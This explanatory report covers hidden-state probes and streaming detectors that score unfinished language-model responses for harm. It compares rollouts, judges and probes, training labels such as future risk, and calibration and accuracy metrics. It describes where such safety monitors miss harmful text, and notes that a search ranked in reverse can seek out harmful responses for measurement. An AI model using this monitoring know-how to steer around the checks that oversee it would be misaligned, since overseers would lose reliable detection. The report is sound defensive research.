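# Using hidden-state probes to score partial generations for harmfulness during search: accuracy, calibration and pitfalls

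## What is a hidden-state probe, and why score an unfinished response?

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it writes. Researchers have trained probes to detect hallucinations, false statements and dangerous requests. In this report, the probe scores an unfinished response, and a higher score points to more harm. A program that explores many possible responses can then use the scores to choose which to continue and which to abandon. Google DeepMind already runs probes on public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

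### How one prompt leads to a tree of responses

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

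The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token opens a branch, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete response. With 10 plausible choices at every step, there are 100 beginnings after two tokens and 10^20 after twenty, which is roughly one sentence. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

Real models have fewer plausible options than that. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment tuning, the training that makes a raw model helpful and safe, typically cut this number by a factor of two to five. In the most extreme cases it fell from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response, and it often shrank further as the text grew. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2,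 20 steps would give only about 38 effective sequences, though 200 steps would still give some 7 × 10^15. The measure also leaves out unlikely text by design, because Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 90% of the probability at each step. A harmful response from a well-trained model may well fall in the remaining 10%.

The branches can also diverge suddenly. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token, swapped in other likely tokens and sampled 30 completions from each. For one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote a wrong name and the wrong answer became the most likely. Other forks occurred at innocuous tokens, such as an opening parenthesis. The tasks were puzzles,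 general knowledge and short stories, but Bigelow and colleagues point out that a response could shift into harmful language in the same way.

### Hidden states and the linear probe

The model turns each token in a prefix into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers before producing probabilities. Each layer changes the list in two steps, as *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) explains. An attention step adds a vector that draws on the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward step adds a second vector. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

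The hidden state of the newest token depends only on the prompt and the response so far. A probe can therefore predict later harm only if that text already makes the harm more likely.

The linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

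For example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0), and the probe has weights w = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The sum is 1.5 − 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. If the model writes one more token and the new hidden state is (2.0, 0.5, 2.0), the sum becomes 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the score rises to about 0.97. On Llama 3.1 8B the arithmetic is the same with 4,096 terms. Whether a score of 0.97 can be read as a 97% probability depends on the probe's calibration, which the formula alone does not guarantee.

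Training a probe means choosing w and b so that its scores fit a set of labelled examples, while the language model itself stays fixed. The idea goes back to work on image recognition. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings without influencing the model. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, so a linear classifier could more easily identify what a picture showed from the deeper layers. The thermometer comparison holds only in part during a search, because the probe leaves the model's weights unchanged but its readings determine which text the model continues.

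Many probes in current use are more elaborate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose system guards Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the linear formula but applies it to the hidden states of all layers at once. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. SingProbe, a set of open probes from Ant Group for 29 open models, puts an attention block in front of a linear classifier.

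### Three ways to score a prefix

Scoring a response before it is finished lets a search drop a bad branch after, say, 30 tokens, instead of generating all 500 before it can judge the branch. The search also avoids generating every other continuation of those 30 tokens. There are three ways to score a partial response, and they take vastly different amounts of compute.

One option is to show the partial text to a judge, usually a second language model trained to label text as safe or harmful. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, took about 111 milliseconds per query on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first took 3.8 seconds or more. Small judges built for partial text are much faster. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports 0.37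 milliseconds per token for each response, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters that followed 64 responses at once. The figure is this low because the responses share each step, which takes about 24 milliseconds for the whole batch. A search usually has many branches open at once, so it can share steps too.

Besides speed, another difficulty with judging partial text is that the same opening can lead to very different responses. Lenin and colleagues note that an opening that begins to explain how to make a compound may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A judge that looks for harm already in the text will find none in the opening, whichever way it continues.

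A direct way to deal with this is to sample several complete continuations, or rollouts, from the prefix, have a judge label each, and take the share that are harmful. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines the risk of a partial response this way, and Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with eight rollouts per prefix. If 10% of continuations from a prefix turn harmful, a test with only eight rollouts will include no harmful ones 43% of the time.

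More rollouts would make the estimate more precise, but they already take a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens to analyse a single response, or roughly $2 at the prices they paid. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of where mathematical reasoning goes wrong, reports using about 4,047 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time for 1,610 worked solutions. Solutions to problems from AIME, a hard school competition, took about 7.5 hours each. The compute needed grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more prefixes to test and each of them needs a longer continuation.

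The probe avoids nearly all of this work because the model already computes the hidden states to write the next token, and the probe adds only a little arithmetic. *AERIC* (2026) uses the term "same-pass" for monitors of this kind, which must not run the model an extra time or repeatedly call a separate one. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate judge with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, which is tens of thousands of times as many. The estimate is rough, but even a tenfold error would leave the probe needing far less computation.

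Measurements on running systems agree with this. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the probe increased the time per token by 0.18% to 0.45% with 1 to 32 requests running at once. Khatri and colleagues found that their much larger probe took under a millisecond, while generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Kramár and colleagues reported that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers, although those probes scored users' prompts, not responses.

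These figures come from different models and machines, so a made-up example may help. Suppose a search has to score 1,000 prefixes, each about 500 tokens from its end. Eight rollouts per prefix require 4 million new tokens and 8,000 calls to a judge. At Llama Guard 3's speed, the judge calls alone take about 15 minutes if they run one after another. Judging the partial texts instead takes 1,000 calls, or just under two minutes. The probe needs 1,000 short sums and no new text.

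The three methods can be combined. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Rollouts are still the natural way to check how good a probe's scores are.

### Measuring how often a score is wrong

Suppose a probe has scored ten responses and a judge has labelled them.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
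|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Label | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful | safe | safe | harmful | safe | safe | safe |

Four of the ten responses are harmful, so the base rate is 40%. Acting on the scores requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 flags A, B, C and D. That catches three of the four harmful responses, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags C, one of the six safe ones, a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also catches G, which raises the true positive rate to 100%, but it wrongly flags E and F as well, so the false positive rate rises to 50%.

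The right trade-off between missing harmful responses and raising false alarms depends on how bad each mistake is. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at thresholds where they refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

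AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures the ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores above a randomly chosen safe one. The table has four harmful responses and six safe ones, which gives 24 such pairs. A and B outscore all six safe responses, D outscores five and G outscores three. That puts 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83 because only the order counts.

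None of these three measures depends on the base rate, which makes them easy to compare across studies but also easy to misread. If the same probe, still with a threshold of 0.6, scores 10,000 responses of which only 100 are harmful, it flags 75 of the harmful ones and 1,650 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 96% of the flags are then false alarms, compared with 25% in the table.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives an example of this. The best probe reached an F1 of 0.87 on benchmark collections. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.) On text the model wrote freely, most of it safe, F1 fell to 0.65, even though 96% of the verdicts matched the reference labels. The report attributes the low F1 largely to the rarity of harm. The reference labels were a majority vote of three other detectors, so some of the mismatches may not be the probe's mistakes.

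### Avoiding harm and measuring it

People score unfinished responses for two purposes. One is to steer the output away from harm by dropping high-scoring branches from the search and giving the user a response from the remaining ones. The other is to find out how much harm a model can produce, for instance before its developer releases it.

Plain sampling serves the second purpose badly when harm is rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example that a well-trained model might respond unsafely to a prompt only once in a million samples. Ten samples would then have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an unsafe response. A search under test conditions can instead focus on partial responses with high scores, but the share of harmful responses it finds doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

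The same scoring mistake has different consequences in steering and measurement. In steering, a harmful branch with a low score may reach a user, and a safe branch with a high score deprives the user of a good answer. In measurement, a harmful branch with a low score goes undiscovered, which makes the model look safer than it is. A safe branch with a high score mostly wastes computing time, because a judge still reads the finished response.

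## What should the score of an unfinished response estimate?

A probe learns to predict its training labels, so its score estimates whatever those labels measure. Researchers have used three labels for unfinished responses. Present harm indicates whether the text so far is harmful. The final label indicates whether the one full response that the prefix came from ended up harmful. Future risk is the probability of a harmful ending, taken over all the continuations the model might write.

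### One opening, three labels

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night, and the model happens to write a response that recommends hurting the dog. The table shows that response as it grows, with invented figures for the future risk.

| Response so far | Present harm | Final label | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | no | harmful | 0.02 |
| The quickest way to stop the noise | no | harmful | 0.05 |
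| The quickest way to stop the noise, if nobody is watching, | no | harmful | 0.60 |
| The quickest way to stop the noise, if nobody is watching, is to hurt the dog | yes | harmful | 0.95 |

In the second row, 95 of 100 continuations suggest something like a talk with the neighbour. In the third row, the text still contains nothing harmful, but most continuations now become harmful, so only the future risk changes. The future risk stays below 1 in the last row because a few continuations take the suggestion back, and a judge reading the whole response might not consider it harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows, which would make the future risk in the last row 1.

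The final label is "harmful" in every row, including the one that contains only "The". *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) objects to copying the final label to every prefix because this marks words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe response.

The size of this error depends on where the training responses come from. If they are a fair sample of the model's own output, and 2 of 100 responses that open with "The" become harmful, a probe fitted to all 100 learns a score of about 0.02 for that opening, which is the future risk. Training collections usually contain a far larger share of harmful responses. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues introduced FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts with responses. About 68% of its responses to harmful prompts are harmful, partly because Li and colleagues generated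 extra ones with an uncensored model. With copied labels, an opening "The" after a harmful prompt would score about 0.68, provided the word is equally common in harmful and safe responses. That score is far too high for a model that refuses most such prompts.

The three labels also differ on real data. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a test on 500 prefixes annotated as safe, 350 of which came from unsafe examples. Labeling the prefixes by present harm would therefore mark 0% of them as harmful, and copying the label of the full example would mark 70%. When the model Ling-3.0-flash continued each prefix eight times, 12% of the continuations were unsafe. Some of the gap between 70% and 12% may be because Ling-3.0-flash is safer than the models that wrote the original responses.

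### Future risk depends on more than the text

Write x for the prompt and y for the response so far. The future risk is

R(x, y) = Σ P(z | x, y) · J(x, y, z),

where the sum runs over every possible continuation z. P(z | x, y) is the probability that the model writes z, and J is 1 if the judge calls the finished response harmful and 0 if not. Kavumba and colleagues use the same definition but also allow the judge to give scores between 0 and 1. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, work with the probability of a safe ending, 1 − R, which they call the value function.

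P depends on the model that continues the text, so the same text can have a different future risk for each model. Kavumba and colleagues saw this effect when they trained the same detector on rollouts from different models. The detector flagged 93.8% of harmful responses before the end of the first harmful sentence when trained only on rollouts from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when trained only on rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B.

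P also depends on the sampling settings. The most common one, temperature, makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is below 1. Suppose the next token is safe with probability 90%, and the other 10% always leads to harm. At temperature 1, the future risk is 0.10. At 0.7, the setting Kavumba and colleagues used, it is about 0.04, and if the software always picks the most likely token, it is 0. A probe's score stays the same in all three cases, because temperature is applied only after the model has computed its hidden states.

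J depends on the judge. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, has a middle category called "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. If eight rollouts include one unsafe and two controversial responses, the estimated risk is 0.375 in strict mode and 0.125 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) found that, for the largest model, strict mode agreed better with the labels of one set of responses (F1 of 70.5 against 64.2), while loose mode did slightly better on another (93.7 against 92.1).

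A future risk of 0.3 is therefore incomplete information until someone states the model, the sampling settings and the judge.

### Why exact future risk does not drift

Suppose a prefix has a future risk of 0.10 and the model has three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Future risk after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

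The products add up to 0.10, the risk before the token, because every continuation starts with one of these tokens. The risk of the prefix is the average of the risks one token later, weighted by how often the model picks each token. Here the risk will usually fall to 0.05 and occasionally jump to 0.90, but its expected change is zero. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The exact risk is a martingale as long as the model samples in its usual way, and Einbinder and colleagues use this fact.

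The risk of a single response can still change a lot, and at the last token it is always 0 or 1. Among responses that turned out harmful, the risk must have risen on average, but we can identify those responses only after they finish. Across all responses, the average risk stays constant, provided finished responses are still counted as 0 or 1. This gives a simple check on a probe. If 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the average score is 0.05 at token 10 but 0.30 at token 100, the scores are not the probabilities that the responses will turn out harmful. Einbinder and colleagues warn that a learned estimate may break the martingale property in this way.

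The property also limits how often a low risk can rise to a high one. If the risk starts at 0.02, 2% of responses end up harmful. At least half of the responses whose risk ever reaches 0.5 must end up harmful, so no more than 4% of all responses can reach that level.

A search can filter tokens to lower the average risk after the next token. If it refuses token C, that average falls from 0.10 to 0.055 / 0.95, or about 0.06. Einbinder and colleagues prove that removing every token whose value is below a threshold never lowers the expected safety of the response, as long as the values are exact and some token always remains.

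### Estimating future risk with rollouts

If k of n rollouts are harmful, the estimated risk is k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about

√(p(1 − p) / n), with p = k/n.

If one rollout in eight is harmful, the estimated risk is 0.125, with a standard error of √(0.125 × 0.875 / 8), or about 0.12. A 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. If none of the eight is harmful, the formula gives an error of zero, which is misleading because a prefix with a risk of 31% would still produce eight safe rollouts about one time in twenty.

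Halving the standard error of the estimate takes four times as many rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the number *ProbGuard* uses, an estimate of 0.125 has a standard error of 0.08. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 1,100 rollouts.

Such noisy estimates are still useful when pooled across many prefixes, because their sampling errors partly cancel. SingProbe sorted its 500 safe prefixes into groups by probe score and pooled the rollouts in each group. The share of unsafe rollouts rose clearly, from about 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 43% in the highest, even though eight rollouts are too few to give a reliable estimate for any one prefix.

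Averaging over more rollouts does not remove the judge's systematic errors. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, a prefix that never leads to a harmful response still gets an estimate of about 0.05.

### StreamGuard, a detector trained on future risk

Kavumba and colleagues used rollouts to train StreamGuard, a detector that scores a response after every token. The data came from four public collections of prompts and responses. For prefixes of responses to unsafe prompts, they sampled four continuations from each of four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) at temperature 0.7. They labeled the 16 results using Qwen3Guard in strict mode and used the average as the training target. For the last token of each response, the target was the response's original label. To reduce computation on long responses, they computed targets for most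 of the early prefixes and only some of the later ones. Variants with far fewer targets did about as well.

StreamGuard uses the same formula as a linear probe, but applies it to the hidden states of a separate Llama 3 model, which Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned, rather than to the generator's. This separate model only needs the text, so StreamGuard can monitor a generator whose internals are inaccessible, but it requires running a second model. Its training targets average over four models, so the score is a forecast for that mixture and may be inaccurate for the model it monitors.

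The main comparison was with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Zhao and colleagues trained to detect present harm. They also used rollouts to label their data, but only as a first filter. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations after it were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then judged the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token to fail both tests marked the start of the harm, and every token before it counted as safe. Zhao and colleagues added the second test because a model may be likely to write something harmful whatever the latest token is, so rollouts can make a harmless token look dangerous. Labelling such a token unsafe would be an error for a detector of present harm, but StreamGuard is meant to predict the harm likely to follow. The third row of the dog example, with a risk of 0.60, would count as safe in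 Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data.

Both 8-billion-parameter detectors processed 813 unsafe responses in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. "In time" means before that sentence ends. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of safe responses that share many words with unsafe requests.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5 | 95.9 |
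| Flagged in time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on safe responses | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The difference in misses is about 24 responses out of 813. F1 can mislead on a test with only unsafe responses, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100. The nearly equal false alarm rates are better evidence that StreamGuard did not score higher simply by flagging more. On six collections that mix safe and unsafe responses, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 80.4, although Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on HarmBench.

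These results are weak evidence about whether a detector can predict unsafe content before it appears. In 91% of the 813 responses, the first sentence was unsafe, so there was little opportunity to predict it. The two detectors also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the gain may not come from the choice of target.

A more controlled comparison kept the model fixed and changed how the 16 judgements were combined into one target. Using the highest judgement instead of the average raised the share flagged in time to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms to 6.8%. Using the lowest reduced false alarms to 4.1%, but also reduced the share flagged in time to 82.5%. The highest judgement is a poor estimate of risk, because a prefix with a true risk of 0.10 has an 81% chance of at least one harmful result in 16.

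### Labelling individual words

Li and colleagues built FineHarm to give every word its own label. They first tried flagging words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. They also tried having a strong language model pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, then counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, but not words such as "the" and "of". In "hurt the dog", for example, "hurt" and "dog" are labelled harmful. Under this rule, 33% of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts are labelled harmful.

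These labels are closer to present harm than to future risk, but each applies to a single word rather than to everything written so far. "Dog" is harmful in that sentence only because of the word before it. The SingProbe paper reports substantial noise in FineHarm after a manual check and argues that a token on its own often has no stable safety label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not capture all the nuances of harmful content.

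The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on this data. Like StreamGuard, it is a separate model that reads the text. It learns from the word labels and the label of the whole response, and it stops a response after flagging a set number of tokens. Requiring more flagged tokens, up to ten, raised the share of stops that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

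The monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful and for safe responses) above 95 and flagged harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses and ran it on partial ones. Its macro F1 was 78.6, against 97.5 for a monitor of the same size, and it wrongly flagged 37% of the safe responses, so training on partial text clearly improves accuracy. Harmful words occur about evenly throughout FineHarm's harmful responses, so many of these responses are probably already harmful when the monitor flags them, and the 18% figure does not show that it can predict harm before it appears.

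### Stopping a response and ranking branches

Present harm is the better target for deciding when to stop a response if the aim is to cut off only harmful text. The decision is yes or no, and it should not reverse. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a detector for responses in progress, requires that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens do not change the verdict back to safe. Future risk can fall after a high reading, so a system that stops at the first high reading will cut off some responses that would have ended safely. If it stops when the exact risk reaches 0.6, up to 40% of the responses it stops would have been safe. That may be acceptable where even one harmful sentence would be too many, since a stop based on future risk can come before the harm appears.

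A search that ranks branches needs to estimate their future risk. After 30 tokens, most branches contain nothing harmful yet, so present harm gives them all the same label and the search can't choose among them. Their final labels don't exist yet, and each would describe only one of the many ways a branch could end. Future risk can separate branches that all look safe, as it did for SingProbe's 500 prefixes. The same ranking can be used to avoid harmful responses or, in reverse order, to find them.

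Ranking branches by risk assumes that the model will continue each one by ordinary sampling. If the search keeps filtering, a branch with a risk of 0.4 may be better than one with a risk of 0.3. All the harm in the riskier branch might follow from a single next token that the search can reject, while the other branch might still have a risk of 0.3 after every possible next token.

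## How is a probe trained when only finished responses carry labels?

Publicly available safety datasets usually give one label to a whole response, but a search has to score every prefix. To train a probe, researchers collect prompts and responses, label them, and run them through the model to get hidden states. They then choose which layers and tokens to use, fit the weights, and test the probe on prompts that were not used in training.

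### Collecting and labelling responses

The amount of training data varies widely. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined seven public collections totalling 236,528 examples. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used 52,387 conversations totalling 2.1 billion tokens to train the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Reflection AI's model Beam for help with cyberattacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of their data.

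Language models do most of the labelling. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, several models independently labelled each uncertain example, and the team discarded it if the models disagreed on whether it was safe. Cunningham and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a larger classifier, and this worked about equally well.

The training set needs both safe and harmful responses to harmful prompts. If every harmful prompt came with a harmful response and every ordinary prompt with a safe one, a probe could fit all the labels just by recognising harmful prompts, because the hidden states of a response also carry information about the prompt. That probe would be useless in a search, where all branches start from the same prompt and would get roughly the same score.

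An ordinary test can hide this fault. For example, a test set might contain 100 harmful prompts, of which 90 get a harmful response and 10 a refusal, and 100 ordinary prompts with safe responses. A probe whose score depends only on whether the prompt is harmful would reach an AUROC of 0.95, but it would do no better than chance at telling a harmful answer from a refusal to the same prompt.

To train SingProbe, Ant Group paired harmful prompts with both harmful responses and refusals or safe alternatives. It also added harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, to keep the probe from relying on alarming words.

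Even with varied data, a probe may react to the text around a passage. At one threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 21% of passages labelled safe in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, but 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the flagged passages and found that many looked harmful, so labelling mistakes explain part of the gap.

### From text to a fitted probe

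Running the frozen model once over a finished response gives the hidden state at every token. Each state represents the prefix ending at that token, because no state depends on later text. The responses can also come from a different model. The hidden states are still those of the model that the probe will monitor, but that model might not write such responses itself.

Hidden states take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so at two bytes per number, a 500-token response takes about 131 megabytes and 100,000 such responses take about 13 terabytes. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the states during training than to store and reload them.

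Fitting then adjusts w and b to lower a loss, which measures how badly the scores match the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a score s equals −log(s) if the label is harmful and −log(1 − s) if it is safe. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a harmful example and 2.30 on a safe one, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

All responses to a prompt must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe could score well by recognising prompts from training. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and chose thresholds on validation data that differed in kind from the test data. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations together. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data.

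### One label for hundreds of tokens

The simplest way to train on finished responses is to copy each response's label to all of its tokens and average the losses. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with this method using two responses that share a harmless opening, after which one turns harmful and the other stays safe. The opening has identical hidden states in both responses but opposite labels, so the loss is lowest if the probe scores it 0.5.

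That score would correctly estimate the future risk if the model continued harmfully half the time. But Cunningham and colleagues wanted to detect harm already present in the text, so the opening should score close to 0. They made two changes to the training.

The first change smooths the scores. A token's logit is the sum w·h + b, which the sigmoid turns into a score. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of the latest 16 tokens and applied the sigmoid to the average. If one stray token has a logit of 6, which alone would score 0.998, and the 15 tokens before it have logits of −2, the average is −1.5 and the score is only 0.18. The score passes 0.5 only when five of the 16 tokens have a logit of 6, so smoothing also delays a correct alarm by a few tokens. In deployment, they used an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running average and needs to store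 only one number.

The second change gives the tokens of a response unequal weights in the loss. The weight of token t is

weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ),

where z(t) is the smoothed logit and the sum runs over all scored tokens k of the response. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how unequal the weights are. A very small τ puts all the weight on the highest logit, and a very large one makes the weights equal. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. The table shows the result for a response with only three tokens.

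| Logit | Score | Weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the response is harmful, the weights reduce its loss from 0.96, the plain average, to 0.09. One stretch of confident scores is enough for a low loss, so training does little to raise the scores of the harmless tokens. If the response is safe, the weights increase its loss from 1.29 to 2.92, and nearly all of that loss comes from the token with the false alarm. Training then pushes down the highest scores in safe responses.

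Those peaks matter because a monitor that stops a response at the first flag can raise a false alarm at any token. If each token of a safe response had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of 500-token responses would trigger one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower but still grow with response length.

The weights also resolve the conflict over the shared opening, by pushing its score towards 0. In the harmful response, later tokens with high logits get almost all the weight. The safe response has no such tokens, so its opening keeps a substantial weight. This is a drawback for search because the score of a harmless-looking prefix will tend to understate its future risk, even if the training responses are a fair sample of the model's output. The order of the scores can still be informative, as SingProbe's rollout test suggests, since its loss works in a similar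 way.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. They compared the probes at their usual refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, so the better probes caught more attacks without raising more false alarms on ordinary chats. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks, each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. On harmless scientific questions, however, the probe raised more false alarms than separate classifiers did.

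### SingProbe's adaptive weights

The *SingProbe Technical Report* objects that these weights depend on the probe's own logits, which mean little at the start of training. If the logits −2, 0 and 3 came from a randomly initialized probe, 95% of the loss would fall on an arbitrary token, and training would amplify the noise.

SingProbe's loss starts with nearly equal weights and makes them unequal only once the scores have spread out. The weight of a token with score s is proportional to

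exp(β·s/T), with β = min(1, spread/c),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores across tokens, and T and c are constants. Take c = 0.1 as an example. If all scores lie close to 0.5 with a spread of 0.01, β is 0.1 and the weights are almost equal. Once the spread reaches 0.1, β is 1 and the weighting has its full effect. This protects against early noise only if untrained scores lie close together. Random scores with a wide spread would switch the weighting on just as well.

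Ant Group compared the losses using the same data, language model and probe architecture. The token AUROC in the table, averaged over three collections, measures how well each probe's scores separate tokens in harmful passages from tokens in safe ones.

| Loss | Token AUROC | Response AUROC | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.9228 | 0.9739 | 0.8535 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.9478 | 0.9875 | 0.8652 |
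| SingProbe | 0.9481 | 0.9887 | 0.8728 |

Weighting the tokens clearly helps, but the adaptive version adds only 0.0003 to the token AUROC, so early noise seems to have done little lasting harm to performance in this test. All three probes had a false positive rate of about 0.01% on responses to ordinary questions about maths, coding and general knowledge, so the choice of loss made no visible difference there.

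### How precisely the labels must locate the harm

Weighting is of limited help when texts are very long. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and label every passage. They then trained the same kind of probe either with a label for each passage or with one label for the whole conversation, in both cases using the kind of weights Cunningham and colleagues introduced.

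The accuracy figures here are partial AUROCs, which count only false positive rates up to 10% but keep the usual scale. On users' requests, the probe trained on passage labels reached 0.900 and the one trained on conversation labels reached 0.641. On the model's own output, the figures were 0.863 and 0.614. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

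A probe trained on a single label can thus learn to detect harm without learning where it occurs. The median conversation in this data had about 19,000 tokens, so the loss of precision is probably much smaller for a single response of a few hundred tokens.

### Choosing layers and "safety neurons"

Researchers also disagree on how many layers a probe should read. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues used all layers, which let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and got worse results whenever they used fewer.

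SingProbe gained much less from additional layers. Its response AUROC was 0.9648 with the final layer alone and 0.9677 with three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore fell from 3.5% to 3.2%. On partial responses, AUROC rose from 0.9767 to 0.9823. Ant Group chose three layers because using more added overhead but little accuracy.

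The two results are compatible. SingProbe's attention block can extract more from a single layer than a linear formula can. Cunningham and colleagues also measured missed attacks at a very low refusal rate, where small improvements in ranking can matter a lot.

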